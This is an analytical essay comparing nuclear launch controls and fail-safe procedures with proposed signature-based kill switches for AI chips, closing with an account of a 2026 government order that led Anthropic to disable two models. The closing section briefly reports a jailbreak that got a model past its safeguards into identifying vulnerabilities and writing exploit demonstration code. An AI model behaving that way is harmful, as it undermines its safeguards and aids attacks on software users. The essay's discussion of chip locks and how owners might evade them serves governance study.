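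Perimeter may have made Soviet leaders less hasty. According to WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again*, Yarynich and another Russian specialist, Alexander Zheleznyakov, said its designers wanted to restrain leaders who might fire too early in a crisis. A leader who was unsure about a warning could send the preliminary command and wait, confident that somebody could still retaliate if he died. But sending that command is a much easier decision than launching. After a false alarm and a badly timed communications failure, the launch decision could have passed to a few officers in a bunker, though they would still have needed evidence of nuclear explosions.

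### Britain's letters of last resort

A new British prime minister writes identical letters by hand to the commanders of the country's four missile submarines. Each letter stays in a safe aboard the submarine, and the commander opens it only if an attack appears to have destroyed the British government, including any ministers the prime minister has named to decide in his place. When the prime minister leaves office, officials destroy the letters unopened.

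According to *The Human Button*, a 2008 BBC radio documentary, the letter can order the commander to retaliate, order him not to, tell him to use his own judgement, or tell him to put the submarine under an ally's command if possible. Because the submarine has no PAL to unlock, the crew can carry out an order to fire without outside help.

The commander also has to decide what silence means. One of his checks is reportedly whether BBC Radio 4 is still broadcasting. Unlike an American bomber commander in 1960, he can spend hours or days listening without much risk of losing his weapons, because an enemy would have great difficulty finding his submarine.

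The letter keeps the decision with the elected leader, but he has to make it in peacetime, without knowing who will attack, how or why. If he tells the commander to use his own judgement, he has in effect pre-delegated the decision to one officer at sea. A submarine already on patrol presumably keeps its old letter until it returns to port, even if the prime minister changes his mind or loses an election.

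### Were the exceptions narrow, and did they deter?

A force meant for retaliation probably needed something like these arrangements, because an enemy who believed that killing one leader would prevent any response would have more reason to try. A written rule could also be safer than none. Eisenhower's instructions at least let the president set the limits, which Curtis LeMay had set for himself in his secret arrangement of 1950.

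The National Security Archive emphasises how narrow those limits were. Commanders had no blanket permission to use nuclear weapons, and an attack on American troops overseas did not allow them to strike the Soviet Union. A clash over Berlin was one of the most likely ways for a war to begin, so this restriction might have kept a local battle from destroying both countries.

A record from October 1968 weakens that defence. The instructions then in force, code-named Furtherance, called for a "full nuclear response" against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack. This applied even if the attack was conventional or accidental, and whichever country was responsible. Bundy's summary four years earlier had mentioned neither China nor a full response to a conventional attack. Johnson's advisers unanimously recommended a change, and Walt Rostow, Bundy's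 successor, told Johnson, "This was dangerous." Johnson approved new instructions the next day. They allowed a limited response against the country that had attacked and required a conventional response to a conventional attack.

As Ellsberg pointed out, a plan to retaliate after the president's death can deter an enemy only if the enemy knows or suspects that it exists, yet the United States kept its plan secret and the Soviet Union did not announce Perimeter. Soviet planners may have guessed that American generals could act alone, but the secrecy made this less certain and kept American voters from judging the risk. Perimeter could at least have reassured Soviet leaders even if the enemy did not know about it. Britain handled this better by making the letters' existence public and keeping only their contents secret.

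Promises to other governments had similar exceptions, as in NATO's Athens guidelines and Canada's 1965 list of emergencies. The Thor missiles in Britain are a partial counterexample, because no known standing arrangement let one government launch them if the other did not respond. Both countries could accept this more easily because they also had bombers. States seem to have made exceptions mainly where a missing approval would have disabled forces they were counting on. Outsiders often could not tell from the published rule that an exception existed.

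## Choosing whether consent starts, continues or stops the activity

When nobody can reach a key holder, the outcome depends on whether their consent is needed to start an activity or to continue it. A missile that needs a president's order to launch stays in its silo, while the chips in a data centre that needs a regulator's weekly signature to keep running will stop.

A nuclear key lets someone use an inactive weapon once. An order to halt stops something already running. A continuing authorization, such as Buterin's weekly signature, lets something keep running until the authorization lapses.

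| | Nuclear key | Order to halt | Continuing authorization |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the key holder is silent | The weapon stays inactive | The activity goes on | The activity stops |
| If a message gets lost | A valid order fails | The halt fails | Innocent users lose service |
| If the holder has second thoughts | Too late once the weapon is on its way | Can let the activity restart | Can refuse next time |

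*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) gives the main reason to prefer requiring continuing consent for AI chips to run. Nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to chips in an unknown place, behind shielding and with no internet connection. If those chips need recent permission to work, they will stop without a signal once it expires.

### Bombers that turned back

The nearest nuclear equivalent is a procedure the US Air Force called Fail Safe. In 1958 the Air Force's chief of staff worried that Soviet bombs might destroy his alert bombers on the ground, because warning was poor and Washington had no quick way to decide. According to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From Chief of Staff, USAF, to the JCS*, he told the Strategic Air Command to launch those bombers automatically in a defence emergency. Before take-off, each crew learned a point on its route where it had to turn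 for home unless it had received a "go" word.

In tests, the order to proceed reached 95% of the aircraft, so about five in every 100 bombers would have gone home even though the order was genuine. The Air Force hoped to improve on this, but it was the right kind of error to accept, because bombers attacking without an order could have started a war. The memorandum also pointed out that nobody could turn back a missile, so bombers were the better response to a warning that might be false.

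President Eisenhower approved the system that year under the name "Positive Control" (Burr, 2001, *Launch on Warning*). The name is confusing, because a rule that prevents an attack unless someone orders it is usually called negative control. In Burr's account, the bombers would circle in the far north until ordered to attack or return, whereas in the Air Force memorandum they would turn back on their own. In both accounts, they would attack only if ordered to.

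Once a crew had its orders and flew past the turning point, the default changed from turning back to continuing the attack. Time's *The Safety Catch On the Deterrent*, an article from the period, reported that commanders could still recall an aircraft at any moment before it dropped its bombs. But they now had to get a message through, so a radio failure, which would have prevented an attack if it happened before the turning point, would have let the attack continue.

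Even with this procedure, launching bombers on a false alert carried some risk, because Soviet radar operators might have seen the bombers approaching and could not have known whether the crews had a go word. The chief of staff thought the procedure let him launch them "without the slightest risk."

The procedure also differed from Buterin's scheme in ways that made it easier to operate. The go word came from one chain of command, so no second government could withhold it. Each flight had one turning point instead of 52 deadlines a year. A bomber had to land within hours in any case, and nobody on the ground relied on it to stay in the air.

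### How many signatures to require

Under a *k*-of-*n* rule, any *n* − *k* + 1 key holders can block an action. Buterin's three-of-three rule therefore lets any one holder stop the chips, while a two-of-three rule would require two.

Suppose each holder wrongly fails to sign in 0.1% of weeks, perhaps because of illness or a broken connection, and correctly withholds the signature in a real emergency with probability 0.6. Both figures are invented. Assume for now that the holders are independent, meaning that one holder's failure or refusal doesn't change the probability of another's.

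Three holders who each sign weekly must produce 156 signatures a year. If each signature independently has a 99.9% chance of arriving, the chance that all 156 arrive is about 85.5%, so a three-of-three rule has about a 14.5% chance of causing at least one false halt a year. Under a two-of-three rule, a false halt requires two holders to fail in the same week, which has a chance of about three in a million each week, or 0.016% over a year.

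In an emergency, a three-of-three rule keeps the chips running only if all three holders wrongly sign. The probability of that is 0.4³, or 0.064, so the rule halts the chips with probability 0.936. A two-of-three rule halts them if at least two holders do not sign, which has a probability of 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 + 0.6³, or 0.648.

| Signatures needed to continue | Refusals needed to halt | At least one false halt in a year | Halt in a real emergency |
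|---|---|---|---|
| One holder's only | 1 | 5.1% | 60% |
| 3-of-3 | 1 | 14.5% | 93.6% |
| 2-of-3 | 2 | 0.016% | 64.8% |
| 1-of-3 | 3 | About 1 in 19 million | 21.6% |

On these numbers, two-of-three is better than a single holder in both respects. That depends on each holder being more likely than not to refuse in an emergency. If each holder's probability of refusing were 0.4, two-of-three would halt the chips only 35% of the time, compared with 40% for a single holder.

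Choosing between three-of-three and two-of-three is harder. Requiring all three signatures raises the chance of a halt in an emergency by about 29 percentage points, but it also raises the chance of a false halt each year by about 14 points. If the chance of an emergency in a given year is 1%, the stricter rule is worth having only if a halt in an emergency would prevent at least 50 times as much harm as a false halt causes. Someone who fears a catastrophe could easily accept that ratio, especially if most false halts ended as soon as a late signature arrived.

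Some interruptions would last longer. Schneier describes in *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* how the International Association for Cryptologic Research, a society of experts in this kind of scheme, had to void its 2025 election because one of three trustees permanently lost his part of the key needed to decrypt the results. The association had required all three parts so that no two trustees could secretly read individual votes. For the rerun, it required only two.

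If a signatory in Buterin's scheme lost a key in the same way, the chips would stay off until somebody replaced it. The scheme would therefore need a procedure for replacing keys, and whoever ran that procedure would have as much power as the signatories. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that nobody has built a prototype of multiparty control for training runs, and lists how to handle an unresponsive signatory as an open question.

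### When the holders fail together

The calculations above treat the three holders as separate obstacles. In practice they may share a network, a paymaster or a source of information.

If all three also depend on a communications network that fails in one week out of 10,000, the yearly chance of a false halt under two-of-three rises more than thirtyfold, from 0.016% to about 0.5%. Under three-of-three the chance barely changes, because individual failures already cause most false halts.

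Shared pressure weakens three-of-three more. If the three holders act as one in half of all emergencies, because the same powerful government pressures all of them, the chance of a halt falls from 93.6% to 76.8%. If they always act as one, it falls to 60%, and the second and third holders add nothing. This is a realistic worry because international bodies often share many member states. Buterin's requirement that at least one body have no military affiliation would help against pressure from armed forces, but not against pressure from a finance ministry that funds all three.

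Shared information can have the same effect. Developers will want to protect their trade secrets, so every holder is likely to receive the same carefully worded summary of a training run. If that summary is wrong, three signatures provide little more protection than one. Similarly, the ground crews at Minot in 2007 all held the same false belief about the missiles they were loading.

A false alarm that Burr dates to 1980 shows the value of a separate source of evidence. Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, was told by telephone at night that 2,200 Soviet missiles were on their way. Someone had put a tape for a military exercise into a warning computer. Just before Brzezinski was due to call the president, he heard that other warning systems showed no attack. Two more officials who relied on the same computer would not have helped. A designer who wants independent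 signatures should therefore give key holders independent evidence as well as separate keys.

### How long a halt takes

If chips need a weekly signature to keep running, the holders cannot stop them immediately by refusing to sign. If the holders sign on Monday and change their minds on Tuesday, the chips run for another six days. The delay can be as long as seven days, and it averages 3.5 days if an emergency is equally likely at any moment in the week.

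A large cluster can do a lot of computation before its licence expires. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, mention two thresholds that regulatory proposals often use, 10²⁰ operations a second for a cluster and 10²⁵ operations for a training run. A cluster at the first threshold, running at full speed, would reach the second in about 28 hours and do six times as much in a week. A licence that limits operations as well as time would reduce this problem, because the chips would stop when they had used up their allowance.

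A shorter interval would also reduce the delay. Mark Nitzberg's suggestion of a keep-alive message every minute would cut it to 60 seconds, but then any interruption longer than a minute would stop the chips. People also can't review anything once a minute, so machines would have to send the messages, and the human holders would step in only to stop them.

Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest something similar for longer licences, with automatic approval in normal conditions and refusal in high-risk ones. Automation would prevent many false halts, but the holder's task would become ordering a halt. If the holder was dead, under arrest or unaware of the danger, automatic approvals would continue.

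Grace periods involve the same trade-off. If a late signature still counts for three days after the deadline, the holders have time to find a lost key or repair a connection. But if the chip registers both a refusal and an accident only as a missing signature, it can't distinguish between them, so a developer the holders have deliberately refused also gets three more days. This makes the longest possible delay ten days.

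One remedy would be to let holders send a stop order that halts connected chips immediately, and to keep the expiry date as a backup for chips that cannot receive the order. The permission could then last for a month or more without delaying most halts. However, hidden chips would run for longer, and the designers would need to choose a second *k*-of-*n* rule for the stop order.

### Signing in advance

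The surest way to prevent false halts would be for the holders to sign and publish all 52 weekly permissions every January. Permission could not lapse before the next January, but the holders also could not halt anything during the year, because they could not take back signatures that chip owners already had.

The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), which looks after the internet's address system, faced a mild version of this choice in 2020. Computers use cryptographic signatures to check that an internet address is genuine, and the signatures expire if nobody renews them. Four times a year, ICANN brings together trusted volunteers from around the world to help produce the next three months of signatures. Murphy, a journalist who covers the domain-name industry, says that if the signatures lapsed, people on networks that check them might be unable to reach the addresses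 concerned.

The Register's *Internet's safe-keepers forced to postpone crucial DNSSEC root key signing ceremony* (2020) reports that a safe would not open in February 2020, and a locksmith spent two working days drilling out the lock. By April the pandemic had stopped the ceremony's volunteers from travelling. According to ICANN's *Conducting a Key Signing Ceremony in the Face of COVID-19*, they arranged for separate ICANN employees near Los Angeles to receive the secure items that the volunteers normally brought. Seven people then met in person and produced nine months of signatures instead of three.

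These innocent problems occurred at two consecutive ceremonies, in a well-run organisation that everyone wanted to succeed. They caused no lapse because ICANN normally works about a quarter ahead. A scheme that needed fresh signatures every week would not have had that margin.

ICANN released the nine months in three quarterly batches. In *SKR 2020-Q4 Has been Transmitted to Verisign*, Pavez (2020) announced that the second had gone out at roughly the usual time and that the third would follow about three months later. Holding batches back kept some power to halt the activity, but that power now lay with the organisation that stored them.

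An AI scheme could do the same by leaving a year's signed permissions with a custodian. The custodian could then stop the chips by withholding the next permission, or keep them running against the key holders' wishes by releasing it. This would turn a three-of-three rule into a one-of-one rule, since the custodian alone would decide. *Resourced Authority* (2026), a paper on governing AI agents, argues that whoever holds the key that signs the licences is the governing authority, and the same is true of someone who holds licences that others have already signed.

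### Restraining a reckless developer

Sastry and colleagues argued that requiring consent from several parties restrains a lone actor but also gives every veto holder enormous power. Both arguments depend on whether consent is needed to start an activity or to continue it.

The first argument works well for their own proposal, in which the parties sign a particular training run before it starts. If each of three independent holders would refuse a reckless run with probability 0.6, all three would sign it 6.4% of the time, compared with 40% for a single holder.

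The argument is weaker for Buterin's signatures, which authorize every machine or none. The holders could stop one reckless developer only by stopping all the others, so they would surely hesitate. If hesitation lowered each holder's probability of refusing from 0.6 to 0.2, requiring all three signatures would halt the chips 49% of the time, while requiring two of the three would halt them only 10% of the time.

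A key holder might also be the reckless actor. A reckless holder of one nuclear key can prevent a launch but can't cause one. Three-of-three continuing authorization would stop a developer from acting alone, but any one holder could shut down most of the world's industrial AI hardware by doing nothing. That would immediately affect millions of people who had no part in the dispute.

### What a veto is worth

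A veto's power also depends on the default, as the United Nations Security Council shows. Any of its five permanent members can block a new resolution. Once a resolution has passed, any of them can also block its repeal, which the legal scholar David Caron called a "reverse veto". According to *Ending Security Council Resolutions* (Galbraith, 2015), the United States used this power to keep sanctions on Iraq after the first Gulf War.

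The negotiators of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran reversed the default. The Council lifted its earlier sanctions, but if any state in the deal complained of a significant breach, they would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to continue the relief. France, Germany and Britain complained in August 2025. On 19 September, a resolution to continue the relief received four votes in favour, nine against and two abstentions (United Nations, *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*).

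The resolution to continue the relief fell short of the nine votes it needed, so nobody had to veto it. Russia and China wanted the relief to continue and could each have vetoed new sanctions, but they could not veto the return of the old ones, which required no vote. A later attempt that month to prevent the sanctions' return also failed, according to a United Nations summary.

Galbraith had expected such a clause to give the states that could trigger it more influence over how others carried out the deal. She thought they would rarely use it because doing so would hurt them politically, and she recommended that future resolutions usually require more than one state to trigger termination. Her reasoning supports the second argument by Sastry and colleagues, and applies more strongly to a weekly signature. A signatory would not need to allege a breach or wait 30 days. It could make a new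 demand every week, and although a threat to stop the world's AI hardware might be hard to believe, the other parties might grant a small favour rather than risk a shutdown. Under a two-of-three rule, it would at least need another signatory to withhold consent too.

The Iran clause also suggests a compromise for AI. Machines could renew the permission routinely until a key holder made a formal complaint. After that, the permission would lapse on a set date unless enough holders voted to continue it. A lost key would then do no harm when no complaint was pending, but a developer facing a serious complaint would need active support. During the notice period, the developer could hurry to finish a training run before the deadline. Galbraith noticed the same danger with military force, which states might step up if they knew their authorisation was about to end.

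Iran's representative called the attempt to restore sanctions baseless, and Russia's representative said it had no legal grounds. Sanctions work only as far as governments apply them, so a dispute like this can weaken them. Chips that need a valid signature would stop running without one, regardless of who was legally right. This makes the halt more reliable, but it also makes a wrongful refusal to sign harder to correct in time.

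### Idle weapons and busy chips

A lock on an idle nuclear weapon is a small burden in peacetime. The government has to buy it, train people to use it and change the codes, but on an ordinary day nobody is trying to use the weapon, so the lock doesn't interrupt anything. If the keypad breaks, technicians can repair it without the public having to know. The lock might block a valid order, but that risk matters only in the rare case that somebody gives one.

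AI chips are in constant use, and the same data-centre hardware can train models and run them for customers, so ordinary services would stop as soon as permission expired. Sastry and colleagues warn that disabling chips could cause large financial losses and, in some situations, endanger people. With the figures used above, a three-of-three rule would cause a false halt about once every six years, and businesses and hospitals would have to plan for it. An expired licence could slow the chips instead of stopping them, which would make mistakes less harmful but a real halt less effective.

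Operators of hospitals, power grids and payment systems would have good reasons to ask for an exemption, and armed forces would ask too. Buterin's all-or-nothing signatures would make it difficult to exempt a machine after manufacture, but people could still lobby over which new chips need the device or press the holders to sign a year ahead.

Buterin argues that having to go online every week would be annoying enough to create strong pressure against extending the scheme to consumer hardware. That is probably true, but data-centre owners would also find the requirement annoying, and they have more money and better lobbyists than consumers do.

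His target of a 90–99% cut leaves some room for a planned exemption. Governments could reserve, say, 5% of the world's compute for essential services and cut the rest. Key holders might be more willing to refuse a signature if they knew hospitals would keep working. But that 5% might be enough to train a dangerous model, so somebody would have to decide who could use the reserve and check what they did with it.

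## Building shared authorization into AI chips

Requiring weekly signatures can stop an AI chip only if the chip checks for them and its owner cannot bypass the check. Chips on sale in 2026 contain some of the necessary parts, because cloud companies need them for ordinary security. But those parts check only the manufacturer's signature, and nobody has built a chip that requires permission from several independent bodies.

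The fullest design is the "flexible hardware-enabled guarantee", or flexHEG. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), written for ARIA, a British research funding agency, describes a tamper-proof enclosure that would hold each AI chip and a small second chip, the guarantee processor. This processor would sit between the AI chip and the outside world, check how the owner was using the AI chip and, if configured to do so, block that use.

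| Part of the scheme | In 2026 products | Prototype | Only proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Module that checks signatures | Chips that run only firmware signed by the maker | Guarantee processor that measures power use | Sealed processor that can block an AI chip |
| Test that a signature is fresh | Counters that reject old firmware | None | Expiring licences for AI chips |
| Keys held by separate bodies | None | None | Licences signed by several governments |
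| Replacement of keys | None for shared keys | None | Updates approved by several governments |
| Response to tampering | Enclosures for small security processors | None for AI chips | Enclosures that erase an AI chip's keys or destroy it |
| Inspection | Location software, site visits | None | International oversight of chip factories |

Al Ramiah and colleagues state in the abstract of their "Pause Button" paper that credible mechanisms already exist, but they acknowledge in the body that some are not ready to deploy, particularly those that need changes to hardware.

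### Checking a signature

The holder of a private key uses it to create a digital signature, which anyone with the matching public key can check. The chip needs only the public key, so an owner who read its memory still could not forge permission. This improves on a Category D nuclear lock, which stores the codes that open it.

Existing chips might get a crude version of shared authorisation fairly quickly. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) suggests that new firmware, the low-level code that runs a device, could make these chips require occasional authorisation from the manufacturer or a regulator. However, Nvidia designed the security features of its H100 chip for cloud computers that several customers share, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a RAND finding that these features do not protect the chip from physical attack.

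One alternative to the flexHEG scatters thousands of tiny security blocks across the AI chip, each controlling a piece of circuitry the chip needs. Ten thousand blocks of 40,000 transistors each would take up about 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion transistors. An attacker would have to deal with many blocks, whereas a single successful attack could defeat a flexHEG. But the flexHEG is easier to harden because it has only one secure enclosure and one guarantee processor to protect.

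### Telling a new signature from an old one

If the key holders sign in March and refuse in April, the owner must not be able to reuse the March signature. The chip can prevent reuse by generating a new random number, called a nonce, for each licence and accepting only a signature on that number.

A nonce ties each licence to one chip, which conflicts with Buterin's plan for signatures that work on every chip or none. His signatures could carry a date instead, but then every chip would need a clock that its owner could not turn back.

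Numbering the signatures would be simpler. A chip could reject any number lower than the last one it had accepted, as some devices already do with old firmware. But if the chip had no trustworthy clock, its owner could leave it off for a year, save 52 weekly signatures and use them after the holders had stopped signing. Petrie and Aarne list accurate timekeeping as a requirement.

### Separate keys and their replacement

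Requiring several signatures is mathematically easy. The chip stores each holder's public key and counts the valid signatures. Petrie and colleagues would allow rules under which a licence needs the signature of any one government in a group, a majority of them or all of them.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates multiparty control of training runs "speculative", the lowest of its four levels of readiness. Nobody has worked out who would choose the signatories or how they would manage their keys.

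Requiring several signatures on a licence also gives little protection if someone else controls the firmware. Suppose three international bodies must sign every licence, but Nvidia alone signs the chip's updates. Nvidia could send an update that removes the signature requirement, so in practice its approval alone would be enough. The flexHEG design addresses this by letting a group of states control updates as well. An inspector would have to check who can approve updates, because the chip would look the same either way.

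In the scattered-block design, manufacturers would fix the public keys permanently in the chip. An owner could not substitute his own key, but nobody could replace a signatory's key either. Under a three-of-three rule, losing one private key would permanently stop every chip. A thief who copied one would need only two more signatures to authorise anything.

Designers could allow updates to change the keys. But if two of the three holders could replace the third's key, they could give the replacement to an ally, and three-of-three would become two-of-three in practice. A holder could deposit a spare key in advance, though that would add another key that could be stolen. Petrie and colleagues suggest requiring chips to install an update regularly, perhaps every three months. This would at least put a replacement key on every working chip within a known time.

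### Responding to tampering

Manufacturers have sold tamper-resistant enclosures for small security processors for decades. In 2025 Petrie and Aarne counted four devices, made by IBM and Private Machines, that had the highest rating under the relevant American standard. Nobody had publicly broken any of them, but it was unclear how well they would resist attack by a government laboratory. An AI chip is also harder to enclose because it gives off far more heat than a security processor.

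Opening a flexHEG enclosure would erase the private key that the chip uses to prove its identity. It could also blow microscopic fuses and permanently disable the chip. The designers would keep this mechanism separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger it remotely.

Permanent destruction makes false alarms expensive. If one enclosure in 1,000 destroyed its chip by mistake each year, a company with 100,000 chips would lose 100 a year. An enclosure that only shows signs of tampering would avoid this loss, but inspectors would have to find the damage, and the owner could use the chip in the meantime.

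*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that the protection can be imperfect, but getting around the lock should cost a company more than obeying it, and a state that attacks its own chips should leave evidence. Even a state laboratory could not economically alter thousands of chips one by one. The paper considers a flaw introduced during design or manufacturing more serious, because it could affect an entire production run.

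### Checking the chips that people install

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes testing a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in 1,000, and comparing some of them with the approved design in microscopic detail. If a factory had produced 1,000 compromised devices, the sample would have a 63% chance of including at least one. The chance would be over 99% with 5,000 compromised devices, but under 10% with 100. Sampling is therefore best at catching large-scale cheating. It suits a limit on training, which takes thousands of chips, but a thief trying to copy a finished model out of the protected system might need only one compromised device.

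Inspectors would also have to track chips without the lock. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding the hardware to the leading designs would take 1–4 years, and that older chips would remain useful for the most advanced AI for another 2.7–3.9 years. If manufacturers began in January 2027, the changeover would end between late 2030 and late 2034. Buterin expects laptops to catch up in about five years, so by the time his pause button was fully effective, it might no longer be enough. Adding the lock to existing machines would be faster but probably less secure.

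### How far the nuclear lock carries over

| Feature | PAL | Lock on an AI chip | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic function | No use without a code from elsewhere | No use without a signature from elsewhere | Yes |
| Number of devices | About 100 American bombs in Europe today | Millions of chips | With changes |
| Who holds the device, and for how long | The US military, until the weapon retires | Mostly the party under restraint, for years | No |
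| Who makes the lock | The government that relies on it | Private companies, often in a foreign country | With changes |
| Guards on site | American troops | The owner's own staff | No |
| Changing the codes | Custodians go to the weapon | Holders send new signatures, but replacing their keys is hard | With changes |
| Response to tampering | The weapon disables itself | The chip erases its keys or destroys itself | With changes, because nobody has yet built it for AI chips |
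| If the lock wrongly stays shut | One weapon is out of service | Customers may lose service at once | No |
| If somebody defeats the lock | One weapon may be usable | One chip matters little, thousands matter a great deal | With changes |

The biggest difference between PALs and AI chips is who has custody of them. A PAL sits inside a weapon that American troops guard, so it only has to delay an intruder until they respond. Most AI chips would be more like a weapon that a foreign power had already seized, and Wiesner doubted that a PAL could fully protect such a weapon. The party being restrained would have the chips in its own building for years, with its own engineers, and could buy spares to experiment on.

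The number of chips needed for training partly makes up for this. One stolen bomb could destroy a city, so a PAL has to work on every weapon. A single AI chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, about the speed of an H100, would need more than 300 years to reach the common training threshold of 10²⁵ operations, so occasional lock failures are tolerable. The main danger is a flaw that every chip shares, because it could disable many locks at once. If the locks failed on even 1% of three million such chips, someone who owned those 30,000 chips could reach the threshold in about four days at full speed.

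To limit the harm from a lock that wrongly stays shut, Petrie and colleagues propose a "baseline ruleset", a list of computations that chips could always perform without a licence. It might allow small clusters, or particular models that governments had already approved as safe. But owners would have little reason to install a stricter list later, so a mistake in the original might be permanent. Another proposal would slow an unlicensed chip to 1% of its normal speed, which matches the upper end of Buterin's target.

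### Nvidia and the alleged back doors

In May 2025 members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require checks on the location of advanced chips sold abroad. On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "back doors" in the H20, a chip the company had designed for the Chinese market. A back door is a hidden way to get into a device or control it. The regulator pointed to American lawmakers' calls for tracking features, but it published no technical evidence of back doors in the H20.

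Nvidia denied the allegation. Five days later its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote in a company blog post that its chips had no back doors or kill switches and should not have them. He argued that building them in would give hackers and hostile governments something to exploit. He did not object to optional software that the customer controls.

A published signature scheme would be a kill switch, so Reber's objection applies to it, but it would not be a back door, because buyers would know about it. His argument about hackers is serious, though Nvidia also had a commercial reason to reassure foreign customers.

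Since then Nvidia has accepted more checking of where its chips are. On 30 November 2026 it announced that it would require "neoclouds" (newer companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. The software lets customers verify their chips' identity and location for US government audits, and already covers more than 100,000 chips. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement.

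Fleet Intelligence estimates a chip's location partly from communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers a trusted computer within two milliseconds must be within 300 kilometres of it. An owner can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the answer, but cannot make it seem closer without relaying the signal through other equipment. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, estimates that the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News. It could detect a chip's move from Singapore to Shanghai, but not to a secret building nearby.

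Congress is close to making such checks law. On 3 December 2026 Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed adding chip bills to the annual defence bill (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that his was the last approval needed to attach three bills, including the Chip Security Act. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. At a hearing the same day, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged that people were smuggling computers with its chips into China.

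In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the checks "potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, who cosponsored the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him they could do it. Foster said they never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

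The Chip Security Act deals with where chips are, not whether they may run. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes a March 2026 version that would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips. Nothing in the quoted text would make a chip stop running. The department could choose periodic visits to the owner's site instead of electronic tracking. Rehman, who has no legal training, sensibly objects that an owner who knows when inspectors are coming can move the evidence.

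In July 2026, Beijing nonetheless denounced the move to add the three bills to the defence package as a threat to global supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

### Why a state might refuse another's lock

A buyer cannot easily prove that a complicated chip has no hidden functions. Aarne and Petrie mention long-standing speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards, even though outsiders could read the published designs. They think a weakness in a physical enclosure would be even harder to spot. Pakistan had a similar worry about American PALs.

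A lock that works as described can also be unacceptable to a foreign country if Washington holds the only key, because Washington could demand concessions in exchange for each licence. Adding other key holders would weaken that threat if the rule let them issue a licence without Washington. But under a three-of-three rule, Washington could still stop the chips by itself.

The lock would also constrain countries that buy chips more than countries that make them. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that a state able to produce its own chips could gradually leave an agreement by making new ones without the lock. A country that depends on imports would not have this option, so it would have a strong reason to build its own chip industry, and every advance it made would weaken the scheme.

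### What joint design and inspection could change

Rival states could design the lock together. Each side would have to justify every choice to the other's experts, which would make a deliberate weakness harder to hide. The states could then put inspectors from each bloc in the factories and send finished chips to randomly chosen testing laboratories. They could also randomize which chips go to which customers, so that nobody could steer a bad batch to a chosen buyer.

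If they could not cooperate that closely, each side could make its own guarantee processor to the same specification. Every AI chip would contain both processors and would lock if their outputs differed. Neither side could then use a back door in its own processor to secretly approve a forbidden training run. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the duplication might raise the cost of the security hardware from 5% to 10% of the chip's cost. A third country could also trust the chip, as long as the two blocs did not collude.

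But either bloc could deliberately make its processor disagree with the other and shut the chip down. This resembles the two keys on a Thor missile, except that a refusal here would stop a machine already in use. A majority vote among three processors would prevent any one of them from shutting down the chip, if the rivals could agree on who should make the third.

Joint design would make the lock easier to trust, but the states would still have to agree on who signs the licences. They could avoid that argument by using the hardware only for verification. The chip would produce trustworthy records of how its owner had used it, but nobody could switch it off. Petrie and colleagues think this would give governments no new coercive power, and an enclosure that only revealed tampering might be enough. A state that had refused the lock might accept this, but if the records revealed a forbidden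 training run, its rivals could not use the chip to stop it.

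## Ordering a halt: who can stop AI systems today

Nobody has yet built a shared lock into AI chips, so a government that wants to stop an AI system has to order somebody to do it. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to stop giving foreigners access to its two newest models, and Anthropic switched them off for everyone.

### The June 2026 shutdown

On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which shared an underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against misuse and was released to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted partners could use it, for defending computer systems.

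The government then learned that Amazon researchers had found a "jailbreak", a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that showed how to exploit one. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly passed the findings to the Treasury Secretary (Rasser, 2026, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*).

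Officials seem to have tried persuasion first. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* cites an official who told Axios that the administration had unsuccessfully asked Anthropic to pause the release. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, also said that Anthropic had refused to fix the weakness or withdraw the model.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, requiring it to have a licence to provide either model to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) writes that the department gave the company 90 minutes. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so within hours it disabled both models for all customers and left its other models running.

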